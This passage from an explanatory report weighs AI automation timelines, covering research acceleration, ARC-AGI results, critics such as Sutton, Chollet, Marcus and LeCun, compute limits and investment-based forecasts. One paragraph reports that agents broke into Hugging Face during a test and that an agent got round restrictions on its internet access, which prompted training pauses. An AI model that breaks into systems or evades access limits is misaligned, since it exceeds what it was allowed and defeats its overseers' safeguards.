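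This calculation is very rough. The economists had almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, though they expect the response to be increasing, and they finished before METR published its results on Anthropic. Under their model, research effort has to double with every 4.6 points. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months, but self-reported productivity differs from research effort and is probably exaggerated. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors said that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

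Feedback that passes the threshold can also weaken later. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, even the best researcher can only double its speed. Experiments use most of the compute in AI research (about 90 percent at OpenAI in 2024, compared with 10 percent for final training runs), so a company with a million automated researchers might not have enough chips for all their experiments. And some of the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. If most future discoveries are like that, automated researchers could make them quickly, but the company would have to wait for more hardware to use them.

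For jobs, the most important possibility in the paper is that the feedback could be strong but narrow. AI might become superhuman at improving whatever a computer can score, such as code, mathematics and its own training, while getting better much more slowly at selling insurance or running a school. AI research would then accelerate without most of the economy doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term. They add that such a system might then discover how to make models learn on the job from little data, which would extend the progress to ordinary work. That discovery is the third step of the argument, and nobody has observed anything like it yet.

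### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argues that the time horizons are misleading even for AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the tasks it completes are far shorter than the horizons suggest. He also thinks the gap is growing. At 80 percent success, the horizon for OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days, but Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

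How much this weakens the forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If real-world horizons are always a tenth of METR's, they are 3.3 doublings behind, which delays everything by about ten months with an 89-day doubling time and by 21 months with a 196-day one. If real-world horizons grow more slowly than METR's, the delay gets longer every year and the dates in the table above don't hold for real work. Naam has the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four months, and the researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam couldn't use much data from there because the company has not published the same detail. Both findings could be correct, since METR's concerns well-specified tasks, and the acceleration would then be of the narrow kind.

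### What could stop the run

Companies have increased the compute they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, while the world's total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs therefore take a growing share of all the chips, which can't continue forever. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that share would more than quadruple in five years, and after that training compute could grow no faster than the chip supply.

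The supply also has limits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Data centres need electricity, and many people don't want to live near them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. Money may run short as well. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, more slowly than their training compute, and investors have covered much of the cost. If investors lose faith before AI can do the research, the boom could end in an ordinary bust, as Hanson expects.

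None of these limits has clearly slowed progress so far. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A chip shortage would also weaken the forecast less if better algorithms could make up for it, but economists don't yet know whether they can.

AI companies have also deliberately paused some training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause further training with tools for its most capable models until it had better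 safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a general slowdown. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

Pauses this short barely change a forecast that runs for years. If the whole industry stopped for three months, every date in the table would slip by about three months, or somewhat less if companies kept installing chips in the meantime. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the same months as the pauses, and those models produced the acceleration that METR measured. A company can therefore withhold a model from its customers, which delays any effect on their jobs, and still use it to build the next one.

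## The view that replacing human labour needs a further breakthrough

Some of the best-known researchers in AI think the methods behind the present boom can't produce machines able to do every job, however much companies spend on them. They think only a new method would raise this automation ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland also accept that today's AI lacks some abilities that people have, but they expect automated researchers to supply them within a few years. If the doubters are right, though, automated researchers may lack the abilities they would need to invent the new method.

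Companies now train a model in two main stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its results, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. The network's connections then stay fixed until the company releases a new version. The doubters disagree about which part of this process is the main obstacle.

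### Learning on the job

A new employee keeps improving for months by learning on the job, such as which customers pay late and which office rules nobody follows. A language model can use such facts only while they are in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can read at once, and nothing it reads there changes the network.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this makes language models a dead end. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. This surprised some listeners, because AI researchers often defend larger language models by citing his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge.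 Sutton answers that language models do rely on human knowledge, since people wrote the text they learn from. Reinforcement learning has weakened his objection somewhat, because models now learn from success and failure during training, though still not afterwards.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, complained on the same podcast a month later that you can't tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. He thought fixing this and the agents' other faults would take about a decade. But he called the problems solvable, so he was predicting years of hard work more than a wait for one missing idea.

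If this limit is real, AI could do whatever a competent stranger could do from written instructions, but not work that depends on long experience of particular people, machines or places, such as managing an important client or keeping an old factory running.

Researchers in *continual learning* want to build networks that keep learning as people use them. But new learning tends to overwrite old learning, and a network can also become worse at learning new things. Sutton and five colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Nature* in 2024. Standard networks trained on one task after another eventually learned no better than very simple ones. Resetting a few little-used units during training preserved the networks' ability to learn.

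Developers have meanwhile given models somewhere to keep notes. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Alexis Fox and co-authors won a research prize in 2026 for a system that records everything a model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. Notes probably work well for facts, such as which customers pay late, but are less likely to work for skills, such as playing the violin, because people don't learn those by taking notes.

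### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks AI companies have confused skill with intelligence. A company can buy skill at almost any task by collecting enough examples of it. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something new. He has been scathing about the industry's concentration on language models, saying in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalled in October. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person across the board.)

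An AI system that needs many examples could take over translation, which has millions of them, but not the repair of a machine that exists in only one factory. Chollet favours systems that search for a short program to explain the few examples they have. He built the ARC-AGI tests to measure the missing ability to learn from so few examples.

In the original test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and memorising answers doesn't help because every puzzle has its own rule. GPT-4o, one of the best models of early 2024, scored 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI tested o3, one of its first *reasoning models*, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with far more computing power.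 Chollet had been right that making models larger would not be enough, but o3 was still a language model, trained in a different way.

| Test | Year | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | The same, with harder rules | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best competition entry, 2026) |
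| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Find the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a simple video game without instructions. Every leading model initially scored below 1 percent, which the test's creators took to show how far AI was from human adaptability, The Decoder reported. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and leading models made such an improvement in less than six months.

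The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had also expected AI to need many more moves than people to work out a game. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median for each level among those who completed it. Astra kept notes in a shorthand like algebra, recording where the objects were and what each control did to them.

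### The dispute over 62.7 and 99.9 percent

OpenAI publicised a much higher score for Astra, 99.9 percent, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. Both scores come from ARC Prize, which tested the model with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compressed long histories to make room.

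OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two settings on, the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. For Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

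Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site made this mistake too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large jump.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is clearly better for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9 percent score seems more informative about whether present methods have reached a limit, because a person playing a new game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent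 without. Standard scores have also kept rising, to 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

So language models can solve new puzzles and learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it, and anyone who said they never could was wrong. It is less clear how much this matters for jobs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A company could also build thousands of similar games for a model to practise on, but it could not do the same for most jobs.

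Astra also learned each game quickly only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Systems without that training do worse, though they are improving too. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Another small network trained from scratch has since solved about 36 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet is still right that machines need much more experience than people to reach the same skill, but this limits what AI can do at work only where its earlier training on text is of little help.

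AI took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Most people would presumably find that hard too. If so, a low score would no longer show that AI lacks an ability nearly everyone has.

### Getting it right every time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, has argued for nearly a decade that AI should combine neural networks with explicit symbols, like the variables and rules in a computer program. He thinks networks alone are too unreliable in situations unlike those in their training. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus (2026) called Astra's symbolic notes extraordinarily vindicating. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty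 of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful. It may also count against the view that AI needs a new design to use them, because a language model could have learned to do so in ordinary training. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did, because the company has not explained in much detail how the system works.

Without better reliability, AI can't take over work in which mistakes are serious and hard to notice, such as dispensing medicines or auditing accounts. A firm could still use AI for this work, but it would have to pay someone to check the results. Karpathy says of self-driving cars that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. The extra nines matter because jobs have many steps. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects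 itself, it completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 90 percent of the time.

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic in talks in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, because their errors would multiply as their answers got longer. That claim of a fixed limit has mostly failed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents in October 2026 completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If errors simply multiplied, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46 percent would fall to 21. Models now notice and correct many of their own mistakes. (The longer tasks may also have been easier in other ways. Agents did best at monitoring training runs,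 which can take hours without requiring much skill.)

But a success rate of 46 percent is low, and Marcus's point about robustness still holds. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cited by The Next Web, Astra's rate of made-up answers was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, but its results on banking support got worse.

Researchers who follow Marcus's approach want to build symbols into AI systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13 percent on a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored about 32 percent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with the neural system's winning score of 24 percent. That is a real gain, but the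 combined score is still far below the 91 percent that the best entry reached in 2026.

### Understanding the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. He now puts most weight on a different objection, that language has turned out to be easy for machines, unlike dealing with the real world. He made this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

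The teenager, however, has spent some 16 years watching things move before those few hours. LeCun wants to give machines the equivalent. AMI Labs is building *world models*, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, and what would happen if the machine took a given action. A robot could then test an action in its model before moving. Nobody can predict every leaf and shadow in a video, so LeCun's designs predict a simplified description of the scene.

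LeCun has already been wrong about one limit on what machines can learn from text. In a 2022 interview, he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes that down. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. He has also varied in how firmly he rejects them. In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that they would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In June he allowed that improving them could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that by July he was again calling them a dead end.

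If LeCun is right about the physical world, AI will not be able to do work such as driving on any road, running a chemical plant or lifting a frail patient without world models. But a machine can take over a job without matching people in every situation. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, within areas their operators have chosen and mapped.

World models have produced only modest results so far. In a 2025 paper, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained one, called V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. The arms picked up objects and placed them correctly in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This is impressive for so little robot data, but far short of what factory work requires.

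### Hands

A machine may understand a physical task and still lack the dexterity to do it. Cleaning, cooking, nursing, repairs and most building work require manual skill, so even software that did office work perfectly would leave a substantial share of paid work unautomated.

A test from November 2026 shows that leading language models are far from doing such work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that Artificial Analysis put nine of them in control of a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands and gave each five practice runs at ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine could steer around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. They could move a box onto a shelf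 only by pressing it between the robot's palms. Seven of the nine broke a dish at least once even after being told it was fragile.

Those models wrote code to move the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Robotics companies mostly train networks on recordings of people steering robots through a task instead. Physical Intelligence's π0, a 2024 model trained this way, could fold laundry, so the benchmark probably understates what robots can do with their hands after dedicated training. Scores on the benchmark have also risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra, from September, averaged 46 points out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.

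Some of the remaining problems are in the software around the model. In a separate experiment on real robot arms, Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After Robocurve improved the controls, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the typical time fell from nearly 17 minutes to 4. Each attempt still cost about $13 in AI processing, or roughly $190 an hour, for work that a person could do in seconds. The experiment doesn't raise the automation ceiling, because that cost is far from competitive.

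### Copying a brain

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a route to human-level machines that needs no theory of intelligence. Engineers would scan a human brain finely enough to record every neuron and connection, learn how each type of cell behaves, and run a copy on a computer. A good enough copy could do any mental work the original person could, and learn on the job as people do.

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or some 600,000 times as many. A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists had mapped the connections among a roundworm's 302 neurons by 1986, but nobody has yet shown a simulation that does everything the worm does. Brain emulation therefore seems unlikely to arrive before the other methods, but it could still raise the limit on what AI can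 do if they all stall.

### A new boom or the same one

Even if replacing human labour does need another breakthrough, people may not agree on whether it has happened. For example, companies had improved language models largely by scaling them up until OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Chollet called o3, a later reasoning model, a genuine breakthrough. People who said at the start of 2024 that language models needed a new idea can fairly claim to have been right. So can people who said the boom would simply continue, because o3 was still a language model running on the same kind of chips, and investment rose throughout.

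Reasoning models belong to the present boom because no bust came before them. A forecaster who says AI needs another breakthrough could therefore expect the same events as one who says this boom will continue. Their forecasts differ in substance only if the missing method takes so long that investors give up first. People would call it a new boom if AMI Labs got its world models working in the late 2030s, years after spending on language models had collapsed, but most would call it an update if OpenAI added continual learning to its next model.

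## How likely further booms are

If replacing human labour takes one or more further breakthroughs, the date depends on how often AI research produces a large advance. Forecasters have estimated this in two ways. Some work backwards from what companies spend on AI and what investors pay for shares to the gains both groups must expect. Others estimate the chance that researchers will build human-level AI in any given year, based on how long they have tried without success.

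*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) makes a detailed forecast from spending. Jessica Wachter is a professor of finance at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72. They define a boom as a sudden jump in the AI industry's productivity, to which companies respond by investing. This is narrower than the usual meaning of an AI boom, and investment can also rise without such a jump.

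### What companies are spending on AI

Five American companies do most of the building. Their capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, pays for long-lasting things such as chips and data centres:

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
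| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures are mostly the companies' own forecasts. No company had given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter built theirs from signed contracts, leases and capacity plans. The 2026 total equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent for telecommunications at the height of the late-1990s boom. (The comparison is rough, because the companies also build abroad.)

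Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They now expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, more than the $690 billion in the table. For 2027, Bank of America expects the big data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

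### From spending to a factor of 2.7

Wachter and Wachter describe the AI industry's output with a standard formula:

*output = z^(1−α) × K^α*

Here *K* is the industry's capital, *z* is its productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the capital, assumed to be one third. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because each extra chip adds less than the one before. Companies therefore stop buying when another dollar of equipment would earn just enough to cover its yearly cost. In the model that cost is 40 cents, of which 25 cents covers wear and obsolescence and 15 cents is the return investors require.

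If *z* jumps, equipment earns more, and companies buy until the next dollar's worth of equipment again earns 40 cents. Under this formula, they reach that point when capital has grown by the same factor as *z*. So if we know how much capital they want, we know how large a jump they think has happened. The calculation has four steps.

1. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it.
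2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion in total.
3. Suppose they want *x* times as much capital as before. In the first year they replace $155 billion and add 620 × (*x* − 1). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, which costs 155 × *x*.
4. Setting 155 + 620(*x* − 1) + 3 × 155*x* equal to 2,452 gives *x* = 2.69.

Spending on this scale pays off only if the industry's capital earns far more than it did before. In slides about the paper, Wachter and Wachter put that capital's earnings, before depreciation, at $240 billion a year before the boom and $680 billion a year once the industry has adjusted to a single boom.

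The factor of 2.7 is a rough estimate. The 2027 estimate makes up 44 percent of the spending, and if companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the factor would be 2.4. It would be 2.2 if AI equipment lost value at 15 percent a year instead of 25. It would be between 3.4 and 5 if companies did most of their catching up near the end of the period, which is closer to what the table shows. The same calculation for each company gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Meta also attributed part of its larger 2026 budget to more expensive components, and paying more for the same chips does not add capacity. Overall, the spending seems to imply a factor between two and five.

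### Two coin flips, then 4 percent a year

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another boom of the same size has an independent 50 percent chance of arriving in each of 2029 and 2030. That gives a 25 percent chance of no further boom, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. Including the boom that has already happened, AI productivity would end up at about 2.7 times its original level with no further boom, 7.2 times with one and 19.5 times with two.

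They chose 50 percent because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. Jessica Wachter defended the choice on a conference call by saying that a coin flip is the best way to model "nobody knows," according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026). But the annual chance depends on which question is treated as a coin flip. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of at least one boom in those two years should put the chance at 29 percent a year, which cuts the chance of two booms from 25 percent to 9 percent. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, and nothing in the spending data supports it over 29 percent.

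For the years after 2030 they use share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid dividends worth about 1 percent of their share price. Investors could get 2.7 percent above inflation from 30-year government bonds, and Wachter and Wachter assume they want another 5 points for the risk of holding shares, or about 8 percent in all. People who want 8 percent and receive 1 must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. If that growth comes from booms that each raise AI productivity by 169 percent, then

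*yearly chance of a boom × 169% = 7%*

and the chance is about 4 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of no boom at all is 0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 44 percent, so the chance of at least one is 56 percent.

This estimate depends heavily on the 5 points for risk. If investors would accept 3, the yearly chance falls to about 2.7 percent and the 20-year chance to 42 percent. The dividend figure also omits the large amount of cash that companies return by buying back shares, and counting it would lower the estimate further. More fundamentally, share prices can at best indicate the chance of a boom multiplied by its size. A 14 percent yearly chance of a boom that multiplies productivity by 1.5 fits them equally well, and so does steady growth with no booms. The S&P 500 is therefore no reason to abandon Hanson's view that progress comes in many small steps.

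### What more booms would add to output

Before the boom, the AI industry produced 3.1 percent of American output. If it grew to 2.7 times that size, it would add about 5 percent to GDP, and at 19.5 times, nearly 60 percent. Wachter and Wachter's results, which follow, are in addition to ordinary growth.

| Further booms in 2029–30 | Chance | AI productivity, compared with before | AI share of output | Total addition to GDP | Addition per year, 2024–30 |
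|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 38.7% | 58.2% | 8.3% |

For the last case, Wachter and Wachter give up to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030 in their abstract, but about 40 in their introduction. The 58.2 in the table is how much larger the economy would be once AI companies had bought all the equipment that the booms justified, which would take several more years after a boom in 2030. Elsewhere in the paper, companies close only a third of the gap in equipment each year, which would make the addition in 2030 about 40 percent. This is probably the source of the introduction's figure, though Wachter and Wachter don't explain it. (The 38.7 in the table is the AI industry's share of output.) So 40 is the better figure for 2030, and 58 for some years later. On the conference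 call, Jessica Wachter spoke of over 50 points "by the early 2030s," as The Capitol Forum recorded.

Without further booms, AI's effect would be on the scale of software's. Jessica Wachter compared its annual size with that of the information technology boom of the 1990s. It is still several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. With booms continuing at 4 percent a year, AI would add an average of about 30 percent to GDP by 2050 if neither coin flip succeeds and 231 percent if both do.

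None of these cases matches what some AI executives forecast. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion. That is 22 times what they expect the AI industry to produce after 2027, so reaching it would take about three more booms. Their probabilities imply roughly a 25 percent chance of at least three by 2050.

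Their model can't be used to estimate how many people would lose their jobs, because it assumes that wages adjust smoothly enough to keep everyone in work, however productive AI becomes. It also holds the rest of the economy fixed. When a law firm gets more done with cheap AI, the results count only what the firm pays the AI company, and Jessica Wachter agreed on the call that this makes the growth figures too low. The forecast is therefore about productivity, and even in its largest case, either people or machines could be doing most of the work.

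### Whether the spending is a bubble

The forecast also relies on the companies' judgment. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter call the factor of 2.7 an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may all be too optimistic, or may be building for market shares they can't all win.

In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker thinks current share prices make sense only if productivity grows by 4 to 5 percent a year, and he takes this as evidence of a bubble. His figure is fairly close to growth in the case with one further boom, which adds 2.8 points a year to the ordinary rate. Baker and the Wachters therefore roughly agree about what investors expect, but disagree about whether those expectations are realistic.

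Productivity statistics so far offer little support for investors' expectations of AI. American labour productivity has recently grown by about 2.5 percent a year, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom vanishes after adjustments for working hours or for how fully firms use their capacity. The gains may still come. The delay could reflect the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology raises measured productivity only after firms have adapted to it.

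Servaas Storm (2026), an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues much more confidently in *Russell's Teapot* that they won't. He wrote in April that the AI bubble was about to pop. He pointed to AI companies running short of cash, a price war with Chinese competitors, trouble among the private lenders who finance data centres, and rising energy costs and interest rates. Even without these problems, he thinks AI will raise productivity too little to repay the investment, because people have to supervise it and fix its mistakes.

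The bubble had not popped by November. Storm had also expected companies to struggle to turn their budgets into working data centres, since builders had started on only a third of the American ones announced. Yet the four largest spenders invested over $515 billion in nine months, and the only cut Fitzgerald reports is $5 billion at Microsoft, because of late deliveries. Storm's warning about cash has proved more accurate. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting those results. They still make large profits, so they can borrow for a while, but they can't increase spending faster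 than income for long.

Investors can also overbuild while acting reasonably. In *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economist Geng Li describes a model in which nobody knows how large a technology's gain is until somebody has built enough to find out. Suppose companies double their capacity and sell all of it. They now know that the gain is at least twofold and may reasonably double capacity again. If demand turns out to support only three times the original capacity, a quarter of what they own stands idle, even though the technology tripled what they could sell.

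In Li's model, investment accelerates in this way if each success makes investors sufficiently more hopeful. More exactly, it accelerates if the chance that the gain stops at its present level, given that it has got that far, falls by more than half whenever the proven gain doubles, by more than two-thirds whenever it triples, and so on. Spending then grows fastest just before companies discover that they have built too much. It can therefore overstate the true gain even if the Wachters are right that companies invest rationally. By early 2026, American investment in equipment and intellectual property had nearly returned to its 2000 peak of 11.5 percent of GDP.

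The American railway boom led to a crash but also built a useful network. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), railway companies borrowed heavily to lay track, and when investors stopped buying their bonds, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's largest banks, setting off the panic of 1873. But the network kept growing after the crash. It had 9,000 miles of line in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. Owners eventually abandoned about 63 percent of the 1916 mileage, mostly because of cars and motorways, but those lines had been useful for decades. Telecommunications companies also laid far more optical fibre in the 1990s than anyone needed at the time, and Jessica Wachter says all of it is now in use.

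Unused AI chips would not hold their value as well until demand arrived. If they lose 25 percent of their value each year, as the Wachters assume, less than a quarter remains after five years. The buildings and power connections last much longer, but they make up only about a third of a data centre's cost.

AI shares could also crash even if the technology succeeds. EconoFact describes a "profitability bust," in which AI becomes a standard product, competition drives down its price, and the gains go to the firms that use it. Share prices are therefore an unreliable guide to automation, and a crash would not by itself refute Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast unless it came soon enough to cut off the money for research.

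### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates can indicate whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, whichever companies win. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. If many investors expected either outcome, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that investors generally did not expect AI to bring about either outcome within about 30 years.

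How much interest rates should rise depends on how sure investors are that growth will speed up. Suppose a simple model in which each doubling of income is worth the same to people. If investors see a 50 percent chance that annual growth will rise by 8 percentage points in 15 years, the 30-year rate rises by about 1.4 points. If they are certain, it rises by 4. In May 2026, 30-year bonds paid 2.7 percent after inflation. That is strong evidence against investors confidently expecting explosive growth, but only weak evidence against their seeing an even chance of it, because nobody knows exactly what the rate would be without AI.

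Wachter and Wachter find an even weaker signal. Under their middle assumption about how much people dislike risk, booms raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, even once AI dominates the economy. The booms make people richer on average but also make the future less certain, so cautious people buy safe bonds, which holds the rate down. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise. Ordinary changes in government borrowing can hide a movement that small. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more and push rates down, so interest rates are better evidence of what bondholders expect for themselves than of how much work machines will do.

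### Estimating an arrival rate from past research

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of human-level AI from how long people have been trying to build it, rather than from markets. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He defined human-level AI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, which excludes physical work.

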